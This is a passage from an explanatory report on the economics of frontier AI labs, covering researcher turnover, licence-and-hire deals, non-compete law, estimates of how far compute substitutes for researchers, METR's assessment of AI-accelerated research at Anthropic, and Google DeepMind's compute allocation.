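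These ratios also depend on how fast a lab grows. If two labs each lose 10% of their staff in a year, one that grows by 150% must hire 16 people for each leaver, while one that grows by 27% must hire only 3.7. Those growth rates are close to the annual averages Zeki found for Anthropic and DeepMind since 2022, so growth alone could account for most of the difference between the two labs' ratios, though probably not all of it, because the actual ratios are further apart than 16 and 3.7.

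People in AI found that Anthropic's researchers had been there for a median of only 0.8 years and that the research staff had grown by about 150%. A lab that grew steadily at that rate would have a median tenure of 0.76 years even if nobody ever left, so the short tenure doesn't necessarily mean rapid turnover.

Public profiles can miss other moves. A researcher who has resigned but can't yet start a new job may keep listing the old one. Labs also use vague titles such as "member of technical staff", which can hide a move from one kind of work to another. Zeki acknowledges that it may undercount technical staff.

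DeepMind's losses look less dramatic when compared with ordinary turnover. The 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, lists 29 authors, of whom 13 have left and 55% have stayed for about five years since publication. SignalFire found that just over half of engineers at large technology companies stay for four years. The mix of specialists leaving and joining is probably a greater worry. Zeki found that 19.2% of DeepMind's recent leavers specialised in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound, compared with 15.6% of those who joined.

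Moving once doesn't seem to make people less likely to move again. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two other founders of Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in January 2026 and left again in August, Zoph for Google and Metz for Meta. Lilian Weng was the fourth founder to leave the start-up within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). These people are famous and had unusually good offers, so we can't infer from their moves how often ordinary researchers change jobs.

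### Licence-and-hire deals

Hiring people one at a time is slow, and the best people often want to bring their team. In a licence-and-hire deal, the large firm first agrees on jobs with the start-up's founders and the colleagues they choose. It then pays the start-up for a licence to its technology, usually one that lets the start-up license the same technology to others. The start-up agrees not to sue over the departures and passes much of the fee to its investors by buying back shares or paying a dividend. The founders and chosen colleagues resign and join the large firm, while the start-up continues with its remaining employees and a new chief executive.

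| Start-up | Large firm and date | Reported price | What became of the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | Turned from a consumer chatbot to AI for businesses |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | About $330 million | Continued with a much smaller staff |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Kept running its chatbot service |
| Scale AI | Meta, June 2025 | $14.3 billion for a 49% stake | Lost business from Meta's rivals and cut 14% of its staff |
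| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest within days |

Inflection and Adept had set out to build their own general models, which would have required far more money for compute. Adept said publicly that its original plan would have required a lot more fundraising. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion and Adept about $400 million, and their investors reportedly got their money back, with a modest profit in Inflection's case. The shortages of compute and researchers were connected in these two deals, because start-ups that couldn't afford enough chips gave up their researchers to firms that could.

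Character.AI's investors did better. The company was worth $1 billion in 2023, Haranas reports, and Google paid $2.7 billion a year later. Noam Shazeer's early departure shows that the people hired through such a deal may not stay.

OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf, which made a programming tool, for about $3 billion. The purchase fell through, and Google instead hired Windsurf's chief executive and about 40 others. Most of the staff stayed behind and at first seemed likely to get little from a deal that made their founders rich. Cognition then bought the company and promised every remaining employee a share of the proceeds. Cases like this may make employees less willing to accept a lower salary in exchange for a start-up's shares.

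Meta's deal with Scale AI, which supplies labelled data for training models, was an investment and involved no licence of this kind. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new lab. The deal valued Scale at about $29 billion and gave Meta non-voting shares. Google and OpenAI cut back their purchases of data from Scale, presumably because they didn't want a supplier half owned by Meta.

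Dividing the price by the number of people hired gives roughly $60 million per person for Windsurf and $9 million for Inflection, which had about 70 employees. Most of the money went to investors and other shareholders, and some of it paid for the technology, so these figures are not salaries. But the large firms might well have paid much less for the technology alone.

Speed is an important reason to avoid a merger. In the United States, a firm must notify the authorities of most acquisitions above a threshold ($126.4 million in 2025) and usually wait at least 30 days before completing them. An investigation can add a year, during which a developer might release several models. Job offers and non-exclusive licences generally don't require notification. With a hiring deal, the large firm can also choose whom it hires and leave the start-up with its debts, lawsuits and less useful products.

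Regulators can still review a hiring deal as a merger. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence, counted as a merger, but cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Germany's authority also regarded it as a merger but had no jurisdiction because Inflection did too little business there.

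American authorities have asked questions about several deals. 钟 writes that a 2025 Federal Trade Commission report treated such talent deals as possible unfair competition, and that the Justice Department then investigated Google's arrangement with Character.AI. But the commission's January 2025 staff report was mainly about cloud companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. It also raised the possibility that these investments could make it harder for others to hire AI engineers. All five deals in the table went ahead.

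An authority would have difficulty showing that these deals cause harm. Inflection, for example, might have failed anyway, and its staff would then have gone to several developers instead of mostly to one. The deals are more worrying when they involve start-ups that could have become serious rivals, but nobody knows at the time of a deal which start-ups those are.

### What makes researchers move

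Researchers give many reasons for moving, and nobody has measured well how much each one matters. Nolan spoke to five current and former DeepMind employees, who mentioned cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, low morale, and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. Five interviews are too few to show which reasons matter most, and people may be more willing to tell a reporter about their principles than about their pay.

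Pay clearly matters. It can probably get almost anyone to discuss a job, and Tulloch did eventually join Meta. But hundreds of people have left Meta, which shows that the highest bidder can still lose staff, even if many of those who left were never offered the famous packages. The Anthropic employees who turned Meta down are weaker evidence of loyalty to a mission than they seem, because their shares had nearly tripled on paper around the time they refused. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September.

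Compute may matter as much as salary to people who want to test ideas. OpenAI's research compute cost roughly $8 billion in 2025, or about $2 million for each of its 4,000 employees, which is more than their average stock pay. Since only some employees are researchers, the amount per researcher was several times higher. Moving chips from one team to another can therefore change a researcher's circumstances more than a large raise would.

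Researchers also follow colleagues to new employers. When John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that people who start companies tend to bring friends with them. A firm that loses one researcher may therefore lose several, which helps explain why a firm would pay for a whole team.

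Freedom to publish is harder to assess. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its internal review and delayed some papers on generative AI by six months. Hurd connects this with the departures. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and then had to build products. The desire to publish may have pushed some people out of DeepMind, but it doesn't explain well why 60% of recent leavers went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which also keep their most valuable methods secret. It better explains why others left to start companies or return to universities.

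A sense of mission can both attract people and lead them to leave. SignalFire attributes Anthropic's high retention to its culture and its researchers' autonomy, but does not test whether growth in the company's share price could explain it. 凤凰网科技 reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 over fears that the company and its competitors were racing to build something nobody could control. Better evidence would be records of people who received several offers, showing the pay, compute and publication terms of each offer and which one they accepted. Only the developers have such records, and they have little reason to share them.

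### Non-competes in Britain and California

The law also affects how easily researchers can act on these preferences. In Britain, a contract can include a non-compete clause, which bars an employee from joining a competitor for a time after leaving. Courts enforce the clause if it protects a legitimate interest of the employer, such as confidential information, and goes no further than necessary. London-based DeepMind has reportedly used non-competes of six months for some staff and up to a year for senior ones, with pay throughout. Fortune (2025) also mentions strict non-competes as one way companies try to keep elite researchers.

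DeepMind presumably pays departing researchers to sit out a year because the field changes so fast that some of what they know will be out of date by the end of it. But the prospect of a year without work may deter recruits from joining. The British government proposed a three-month limit on non-compete clauses in 2023 and consulted again in late 2025 on options that included a ban.

California has refused to enforce nearly all non-competes since the nineteenth century. Since 2024 its law has also declared them void regardless of where they were signed, though a British court need not apply that rule. Most of the leading developers are based in California, so a researcher can often leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic within days. Trade-secret law still applies, but it is much easier to prove that someone took files than that they remembered which experiments had failed. In 2025, for example,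 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files before he was due to join OpenAI.

Evidence from Michigan suggests that these rules affect how often people change jobs. The state began to enforce non-competes in 1985, apparently because legislators repealed the old ban by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming compared inventors there with inventors in states that hadn't changed their rules. Inventors in Michigan became less likely to change employers, and the effect was strongest for those with narrow technical specialities. Frontier researchers are specialists of this kind, although they have far better offers than most inventors did in the 1980s.

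Researchers who change employers take ideas with them. 华尔街见闻 gives the example of Zhou Chang, who led pre-training of multimodal models (which handle images and video as well as text) at Alibaba before joining ByteDance in 2024. His work at ByteDance became part of the basis for its video model, Seedance. Knowledge can also leak in job interviews, where some candidates describe their team's methods.

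When researchers can move freely between firms, a firm that waits can catch up more easily by hiring people who already know the methods, which raises the gain it can expect from following. But it must bid for those people against every other developer. Because a lease on chips can run for five years or more and a researcher may leave within a year, a firm that commits to both could be left paying for compute that it no longer has the people to use well.

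## Statistical estimates: can compute replace researchers?

How badly a firm suffers from having chips but too few people depends on how well extra compute can make up for missing researchers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. A developer that wants to do the same amount of research will shift towards compute, and σ is the percentage by which its compute per researcher rises:

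$$\sigma = \frac{\%\ \text{change in } K/L}{\%\ \text{change in } w/r}$$

*K* is research compute, *L* is research labour, *w* is the cost of a researcher and *r* is the price of a unit of compute. Economists call the two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The standard formula for total research effort *F* when σ is constant is

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

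where *γ* is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, this becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever σ is. The table gives the effect of adding compute alone, with *γ* at one half.

| Compute, with the same researchers | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as much | 1.6 times | 2 times | 2.25 times |
| 100 times as much | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |

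If compute and researchers are substitutes, the firm with the most chips can win with an ordinary research staff. A firm with an enormous staff could in principle win with few chips, but experienced researchers are too scarce for any firm to hire that many. If σ is 0.5, no amount of compute will double what a given staff achieves.

If compute and researchers are complements, buying more of one also raises the price of the other. Doubling compute per researcher makes one more researcher worth four times as much relative to a unit of compute at σ = 0.5, but only 1.4 times as much at σ = 2. Large chip orders would therefore help explain very large pay offers if σ is low.

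σ determines whether a developer with little compute can make up for it by hiring more researchers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Under the formula, a firm with a tenth of its rival's compute could match the rival's research with 2.8 times as many equally good researchers if σ is 2, or ten times as many if σ is 1, but no number would be enough if σ is below about 0.77.

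### Four developers and two opposite results

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from the data company PitchBook, wages from accounts and job postings, and chip rental prices from Epoch AI. They then measured how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute:

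$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

With a separate constant for each developer, the estimate was σ = 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. Compute had become far cheaper relative to researchers, and developers had responded by using far more of it per employee.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a developer could run, meaning its research compute divided by the compute used to train its models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

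To see why the answer changes so much, suppose the price of computation falls by 90% while the largest training run grows a thousandfold. A full-scale experiment then costs 100 times as much, so a developer that buys a thousand times as much research compute can run only as many full-scale experiments as before. Measured in compute, the developer has bought far more as the price fell, but measured in experiments, it has bought the same number at 100 times the price. The second measure suggests that its researchers can't do without those experiments.

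The choice between the two therefore depends on whether small experiments are good enough. Scaling laws let developers forecast a large run from small ones. Whitfill and Wu allow for this, and find that it doesn't alter the estimate so long as the benefit stays constant. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a few changes that help more at larger scale, and small experiments would underestimate the benefit of those changes.

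The second estimate has a serious weakness, though. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. This fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments, and training compute cancels out of the equation, which then relates only headcount to wages and chip prices. The result mostly shows that developers didn't shrink their staff when researchers became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

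The level of the ratio matters less, because an error in it would affect the calculation only if the error grew or shrank over time. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI in 2024 put other research compute at more than nine times the cost of final training runs, far from a third, but a constant error of that size would cancel out.

| Sample or method | σ, using compute | σ, using frontier-scale experiments |
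|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as qualitatively similar, but an estimate of 0.89 would make compute and researchers weak complements, and the 1.49 is too imprecise to rule out a value below 1. The first estimate, 2.58, may be too high for another reason. Where Whitfill and Wu had only salaries, they assumed that salary was always 40% of total pay. If the value of stock grew faster than salaries, the cost of researchers rose by more than they measured, and developers responded less strongly to that rise than 2.58 implies.

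### Spending on compute and staff

Firms' spending is a rougher indication of how much each input matters. Epoch AI broke down the expenses of three developers, using press reports of Anthropic's projections and the listing documents of two Chinese companies.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
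| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | (included above) | 27% | 15% |

MiniMax spent about $3.00 on research compute for each dollar it spent on staff, and Z.ai about $2.50. Anthropic spent at least $1.40, and probably more, because its $2.9 billion staff figure includes other costs. Epoch calls the Anthropic figures somewhat speculative. OpenAI differs because of its stock pay, which alone came to about three quarters of its research compute spending in 2025.

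If σ is 1 and a developer minimises its costs, it divides its spending between labour and compute in proportion to their exponents in the formula. Labour's exponent would then be about 0.25 at MiniMax, 0.28 at Z.ai and at most 0.41 at Anthropic. One year's spending isn't enough to estimate σ, which requires knowing whether compute's share of spending rises (σ above 1) or falls (σ below 1) as compute gets cheaper.

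### What researchers name as the constraint

In a survey published in 2023 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, AI researchers named talent more often than compute as their constraint. That result is now mainly of historical interest. Frontier developers' research has become far more expensive since then, and someone who trains small models needs fewer chips.

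Later remarks by researchers at frontier developers give compute more weight. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a DeepMind researcher's guess that work on Gemini would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute. With the same staff and σ at 1, that implies an exponent of 0.7 for compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of a dispute about the company's progress, quotes an Anthropic researcher who reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code. These are two people's impressions, and researchers would want more compute whether or not it was their main constraint.

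### When AI does the research

The Anthropic researcher had stopped waiting for code because AI was writing it. In the models so far, chips run experiments and people do the thinking. Once AI can do some of the thinking, a developer can also use chips to increase its research labour. Whitfill and Wu write this as

$$L = H + \frac{A K_{inf}}{c}$$

where *H* is human labour, *A* the quality of the algorithms, $K_{inf}$ the compute used to run AI researchers, and *c* the compute that one of them needs. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who can then improve the algorithms further.

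Whether this loop speeds up on a fixed stock of chips depends on σ. Whitfill and Wu assume that algorithms improve at the rate

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi}F^{\lambda}$$

*θ* is a constant, *φ* measures whether ideas get easier or harder to find, and *λ* accounts for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel. If *σ* is above 1, progress can become explosive when *φ* + *λ* exceeds 1. If *σ* is below 1, a shortage of experiments limits what the extra labour can do, and an explosion requires *φ* to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find this condition implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

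Other models make different assumptions about which input is scarce. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats compute for experiments as the only input to better algorithms, so halving compute growth halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out experiments and examines only when AI can replace human thinking. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) is more useful for planning because it treats human labour, compute for experiments, compute for AI researchers and compute for training as separate possible bottlenecks.

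AI has taken over some of this work quickly. According to Anthropic figures cited in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, AI was completing 26% of the company's internal research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of the effect on progress comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an underlying figure of 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5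 to 2.8), based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

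A separate METR experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), provides cleaner evidence about labour, but on a much narrower question. METR gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compares two models on a single task, so it can't show how much either would speed up a whole laboratory that must share chips.

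If chips limit experiments, doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes from both better algorithms and larger training runs, so algorithms alone would have to improve two to three times as fast to double it. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, gives labour and experiment compute roughly equal importance, so labour would have to become four to nine times as productive, and perhaps ten times once the easy ideas had run out. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

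### How much credit compute deserves

Cotra's calculation assumes that Anthropic didn't increase research compute faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to do so. When AI makes it easier to think of ideas and write the code for them, a developer wants more chips to test those ideas.

Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which progress is proportional to

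$$\text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

If AI multiplies labour by *g* and the developer also multiplies its research compute by *g*, progress rises by a factor of $g^{0.55} \times g^{0.45} = g$. If *g* is 2, labour alone would multiply progress by 1.46 and compute alone by 1.37, and together they double it. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in that proportion gives 44% to AI and 36% to compute, and leaves 20% for everything else.

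The exponents matter a good deal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7 for labour, based on labour's share of American research and development spending, but Anthropic's 2025 spending suggests a much lower value.

| Labour's exponent | Basis | AI's share | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | Upper limit from Anthropic's 2025 spending | 33% | 47% |
| 0.55 | Greenblatt's model | 44% | 36% |
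| 0.70 | American research and development | 56% | 24% |

The larger uncertainty is whether Anthropic increased research compute in step with AI's help. Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives that it did, which assumes that Anthropic could move chips quickly and that extra compute cost no more than the compute it already had. According to Barlark's summary, Tadepalli tested the second assumption and found that AI would account for 80% of the joint gain if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5 times with each doubling. Anthropic would then have made less than a third of the increase that the simple model predicts. Anthropic's bill for short-term compute showed that costs did rise in 2026, though the company clearly wanted more chips if it paid such prices.

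Anthropic's spending allows a crude check. Its research compute cost $4.1 billion in 2025 and around $6 billion in the first half of 2026, or $12 billion a year. If it had grown 2.7-fold a year, as Anthropic's total cloud spending did between 2024 and 2025, the annual rate would have been about $8.6 billion. Research compute was therefore about 1.4 times that trend, which under Greenblatt's exponents would explain about a fifth of a doubling in progress. For Tadepalli's split to hold, it would have to be about 1.7 times the trend. If the trend is instead the fourfold annual growth in Anthropic's compute spending since 2023, research compute was barely above it. The two spending figures may not cover the same costs, and both probably include chips that run AI researchers. Still, they suggest that compute would explain some of a doubling in progress, but probably less than 36%.

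*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. That doesn't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. METR may well have seen the relevant numbers, because *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that lists training compute "in each domain" among the data METR received.

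The same numbers would help settle the disagreement about σ. If research compute stayed on trend while progress doubled, extra labour must be of some use even without extra experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's second estimate must be wrong for Anthropic. If compute rose in step with labour, research effort would have doubled whatever σ was, so the acceleration is not evidence about substitution. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings count against the most extreme bottleneck but leave open a milder one, in which limited compute keeps progress from exceeding several times today's pace.

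Part of the dispute is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had given it more ideas to test, then in one sense AI caused the whole gain, and METR could reasonably count it that way. But a regulator needs to know what would happen without the chips. Tadepalli argues that the larger compute's role, the stronger the case for limiting research compute, and Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Under Greenblatt's exponents, cutting compute for experiments by a factor of 3.3, as in Dean and Larsen's example, would slow algorithmic progress by about 42% if labour stayed the same. If AI did all the research and the cap also covered the chips it ran on, both labour and compute for experiments would shrink, and progress would slow by about 70%.

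## Case histories: Google and Meta

Google and Meta can afford far more chips and researchers than any start-up, yet both have fallen behind much younger companies since 2022. A lack of compute is unlikely to be the reason, since Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024 DeepMind had about as much as OpenAI, and Meta's lab had about as much as Anthropic.

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100-equivalents) | End of 2025 | Growth |
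|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 3.8 times |
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 4.5 times |
| Meta's frontier lab | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 4.0 times |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 5.7 times |

The 2024 figures are rough. DeepMind could have had anywhere from 214,000 to 775,000 chips, and Epoch calls its assumption about DeepMind's share of Google's chips that year "a fairly unprincipled guess". The specialised labs grew faster in 2025, but they did not have to share chips with an advertising business.

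### Two laboratories in one company

For nine years Google ran two large AI laboratories. Google Brain, in California, worked closely with the product teams. In 2017 its researchers helped invent the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. DeepMind, in London, was more independent and became known for programs that played Go and predicted the shapes of proteins.

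By 2022 DeepMind and Google's other researchers were both training large language models, but they didn't always benefit from each other's work. In March of that year Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported that developers should train smaller models on more text, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. A week later Google's other researchers published PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 per parameter. By DeepMind's rule, a model of about 145 billion parameters trained on 2.9 trillion tokens would have been a better use of the same compute, and it would also have been much cheaper to run.

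Two laboratories training transformers on text hardly count as two research approaches, because both would have failed if the method had. DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning and scientific problems was closer to a real hedge against that risk.

Google was slow to release a chatbot. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), a SemiAnalysis newsletter, repeats a claim that DeepMind had one a year before ChatGPT, but that Google held it back for fear of disrupting its main business. The replacement effect predicts this, but the claim comes from a former Google employee who now runs OpenAI's coding product. Google also had another reason to hesitate. Chatbots of the time often made things up, which people forgave more readily in a start-up's experiment than they would have in Google's search results.

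ChatGPT's success prompted a "code red" at Google, and in April 2023 the company merged Brain and DeepMind as Google DeepMind. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis became chief executive of the combined lab, and Brain co-founder Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist. Assistants have so far not made search obsolete, despite fears that they would. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported that search revenue had grown 17% in a year.

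### How Google divides its chips

Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, explained how Google allocates compute in a transcript the company published (Alphabet, 2026). Her staff add up the demand from every business, including outside customers, and calculate how many chips and buildings they would need to meet it. They then ask how much each use would earn, when, and how certain those earnings are. They track the results and move capacity if demand changes. Moving capacity is fairly easy inside Google because most of its own work runs on TPUs. For 2026, this process produced a capital budget of $175 billion to $185 billion, about twice the 2025 figure, and gave Cloud half or slightly more of the compute used for machine learning.

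Such a process probably favours Cloud over research. A Cloud contract has a price and a date, and for several quarters Google has had more orders than it could fill. Ashkenazi described Gemini as a layer that supports the whole company, so its return is spread across search, YouTube, Cloud and the rest of the business, and nobody can measure how much of next year's search revenue depends on an experiment this month. Someone senior therefore has to override the financial comparison now and then. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, holds no executive title but has been doing this informally, according to Cai's Reuters report, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. One person told Cai that Brin had pushed resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human help.

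In October 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that DeepMind's research and model development get compute first, and that Google plans for its other businesses afterwards. He called this "forgoing short-term revenues", according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). Pichai didn't say how much compute or revenue was involved. He also said that the current supply reflects choices he made in 2024.

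First call is compatible with Cloud getting half, since it may apply only to chips that Google hasn't already promised. It is harder to reconcile with other accounts from inside the company. Cai found that Cloud and DeepMind had been at odds over TPUs, and Kan and colleagues concluded in August that Cloud had won. Pichai may have changed the policy after the summer, or he may have been describing a rule that had never constrained Cloud much. Either way, the backlog of Cloud orders, $514 billion by mid-2026, limits what he can give DeepMind.

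The shortage also affected Google's paying customers. In June 2026, Google limited Meta's use of Gemini because demand exceeded capacity, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026).

### Selling chips to Anthropic

Anthropic, a direct competitor of DeepMind, is one of Google Cloud's largest customers. In October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars, and it has since ordered many more. Kan and colleagues estimate that Google is selling Anthropic over 20% of the TPUs it will ship between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027. That doesn't include the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic already rents from Google.

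Google also owns part of Anthropic. According to court documents that The New York Times obtained in March 2025, Google held 14%, could own no more than 15%, and had no voting rights, board seat or right to send a board observer. It had invested a little over $3 billion by then. The 14% stake was worth $8.6 billion at that month's valuation of $61.5 billion, and would have been worth about $26 billion at the September valuation of $183 billion, ignoring dilution from new shares. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that Google would invest another $10 billion, and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets.

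Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, has said that selling to Anthropic follows naturally from being a "platform company", but Google has stronger reasons to sell. Anthropic also runs its models on Amazon's and Nvidia's chips, which it rents from Amazon, SpaceX and others, so if Google had refused, it would have lost a large customer and only slowed a rival down. Selling chips is profitable too. Kan and colleagues estimate that Google takes in about $35 billion in revenue per gigawatt of TPU systems, at an operating margin in the low 30s percent, or around $11 billion of profit. Larger orders spread the cost of designing each TPU over more chips, including the ones DeepMind uses.

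DeepMind could still end up with much less compute than it otherwise would. If TPU shipments stayed at roughly 2 million H100-equivalents a quarter, about what Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026, a fifth of six quarters' output would be 2.4 million. DeepMind's entire stock at the end of 2025 was about 1.6 million.

Whether DeepMind would have had those chips otherwise depends on why they are scarce. If factories can't make more TPUs, every one that goes to Anthropic leaves one fewer for Google. If Google is short of cash or power, DeepMind may lose little from the sale, because the buyer finances the chips and finds a site with power to run them. Both limits probably apply. Google's free cash flow has been shrinking, and the high price it agreed to pay SpaceX for chips suggests that it was also short of hardware.

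Kan and colleagues argue that Google has given up long-term competitiveness for short-term sales. They compare a forecast of nearly $200 billion a year from TPU sales and outside AI customers by the end of 2027 with Gemini's $12 billion a year in mid-2026. This comparison understates Gemini's value, since it sets a forecast against a current figure and leaves out whatever Gemini earns through search. But they make a good point about contract terms. They think Meta and SpaceX have found ways to rent out spare chips and take them back when their own researchers need them, whereas Google sold or leased capacity on terms that give DeepMind no prospect of getting it back.

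The arrangement is a good hedge against Anthropic's models turning out better than Gemini, because Google would then earn money from the shares, the chips and the sale of Claude to its own Cloud customers. It protects Google much less against a general fall in demand for AI. The shares, the order backlog and Google's guarantees on Anthropic's data centres would all lose value at the same time, probably while DeepMind's own revenue was falling. Google's shares also carry no votes, so it couldn't make Anthropic share its methods or put its newest model on Google's cloud first.

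### Shazeer, and Gemini's bad summer

Noam Shazeer's career shows that a company can pay a great deal for a researcher and still lose him over a dispute about chips. Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped build. Google brought him back three years later in a $2.7 billion deal, and he became one of Gemini's three technical leaders, alongside Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals.

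He left for OpenAI in June 2026, soon after telling one of his teams that it had lost compute to another project, as Clark and colleagues reported in The Wall Street Journal that October. The sum Google had paid to get him back equals about three months of its rent to SpaceX.

Google may still have been right not to give him the chips. The report concerns one of his teams, not Gemini as a whole, and the project that received the compute may have been worth more. If every famous researcher could veto a cut, Google would be allocating chips by reputation. There were also other reasons to leave that summer, including the prospect of shares in OpenAI before it went public.

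Shazeer left during a bad year for Gemini. In November 2025 Gemini 3 had beaten every competing model and led OpenAI to declare a code red. But at its conference in May 2026 Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, missed that date and another in July, and never released the model. The head of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis told Nolan, for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026), that by August Google's strongest model on sale, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

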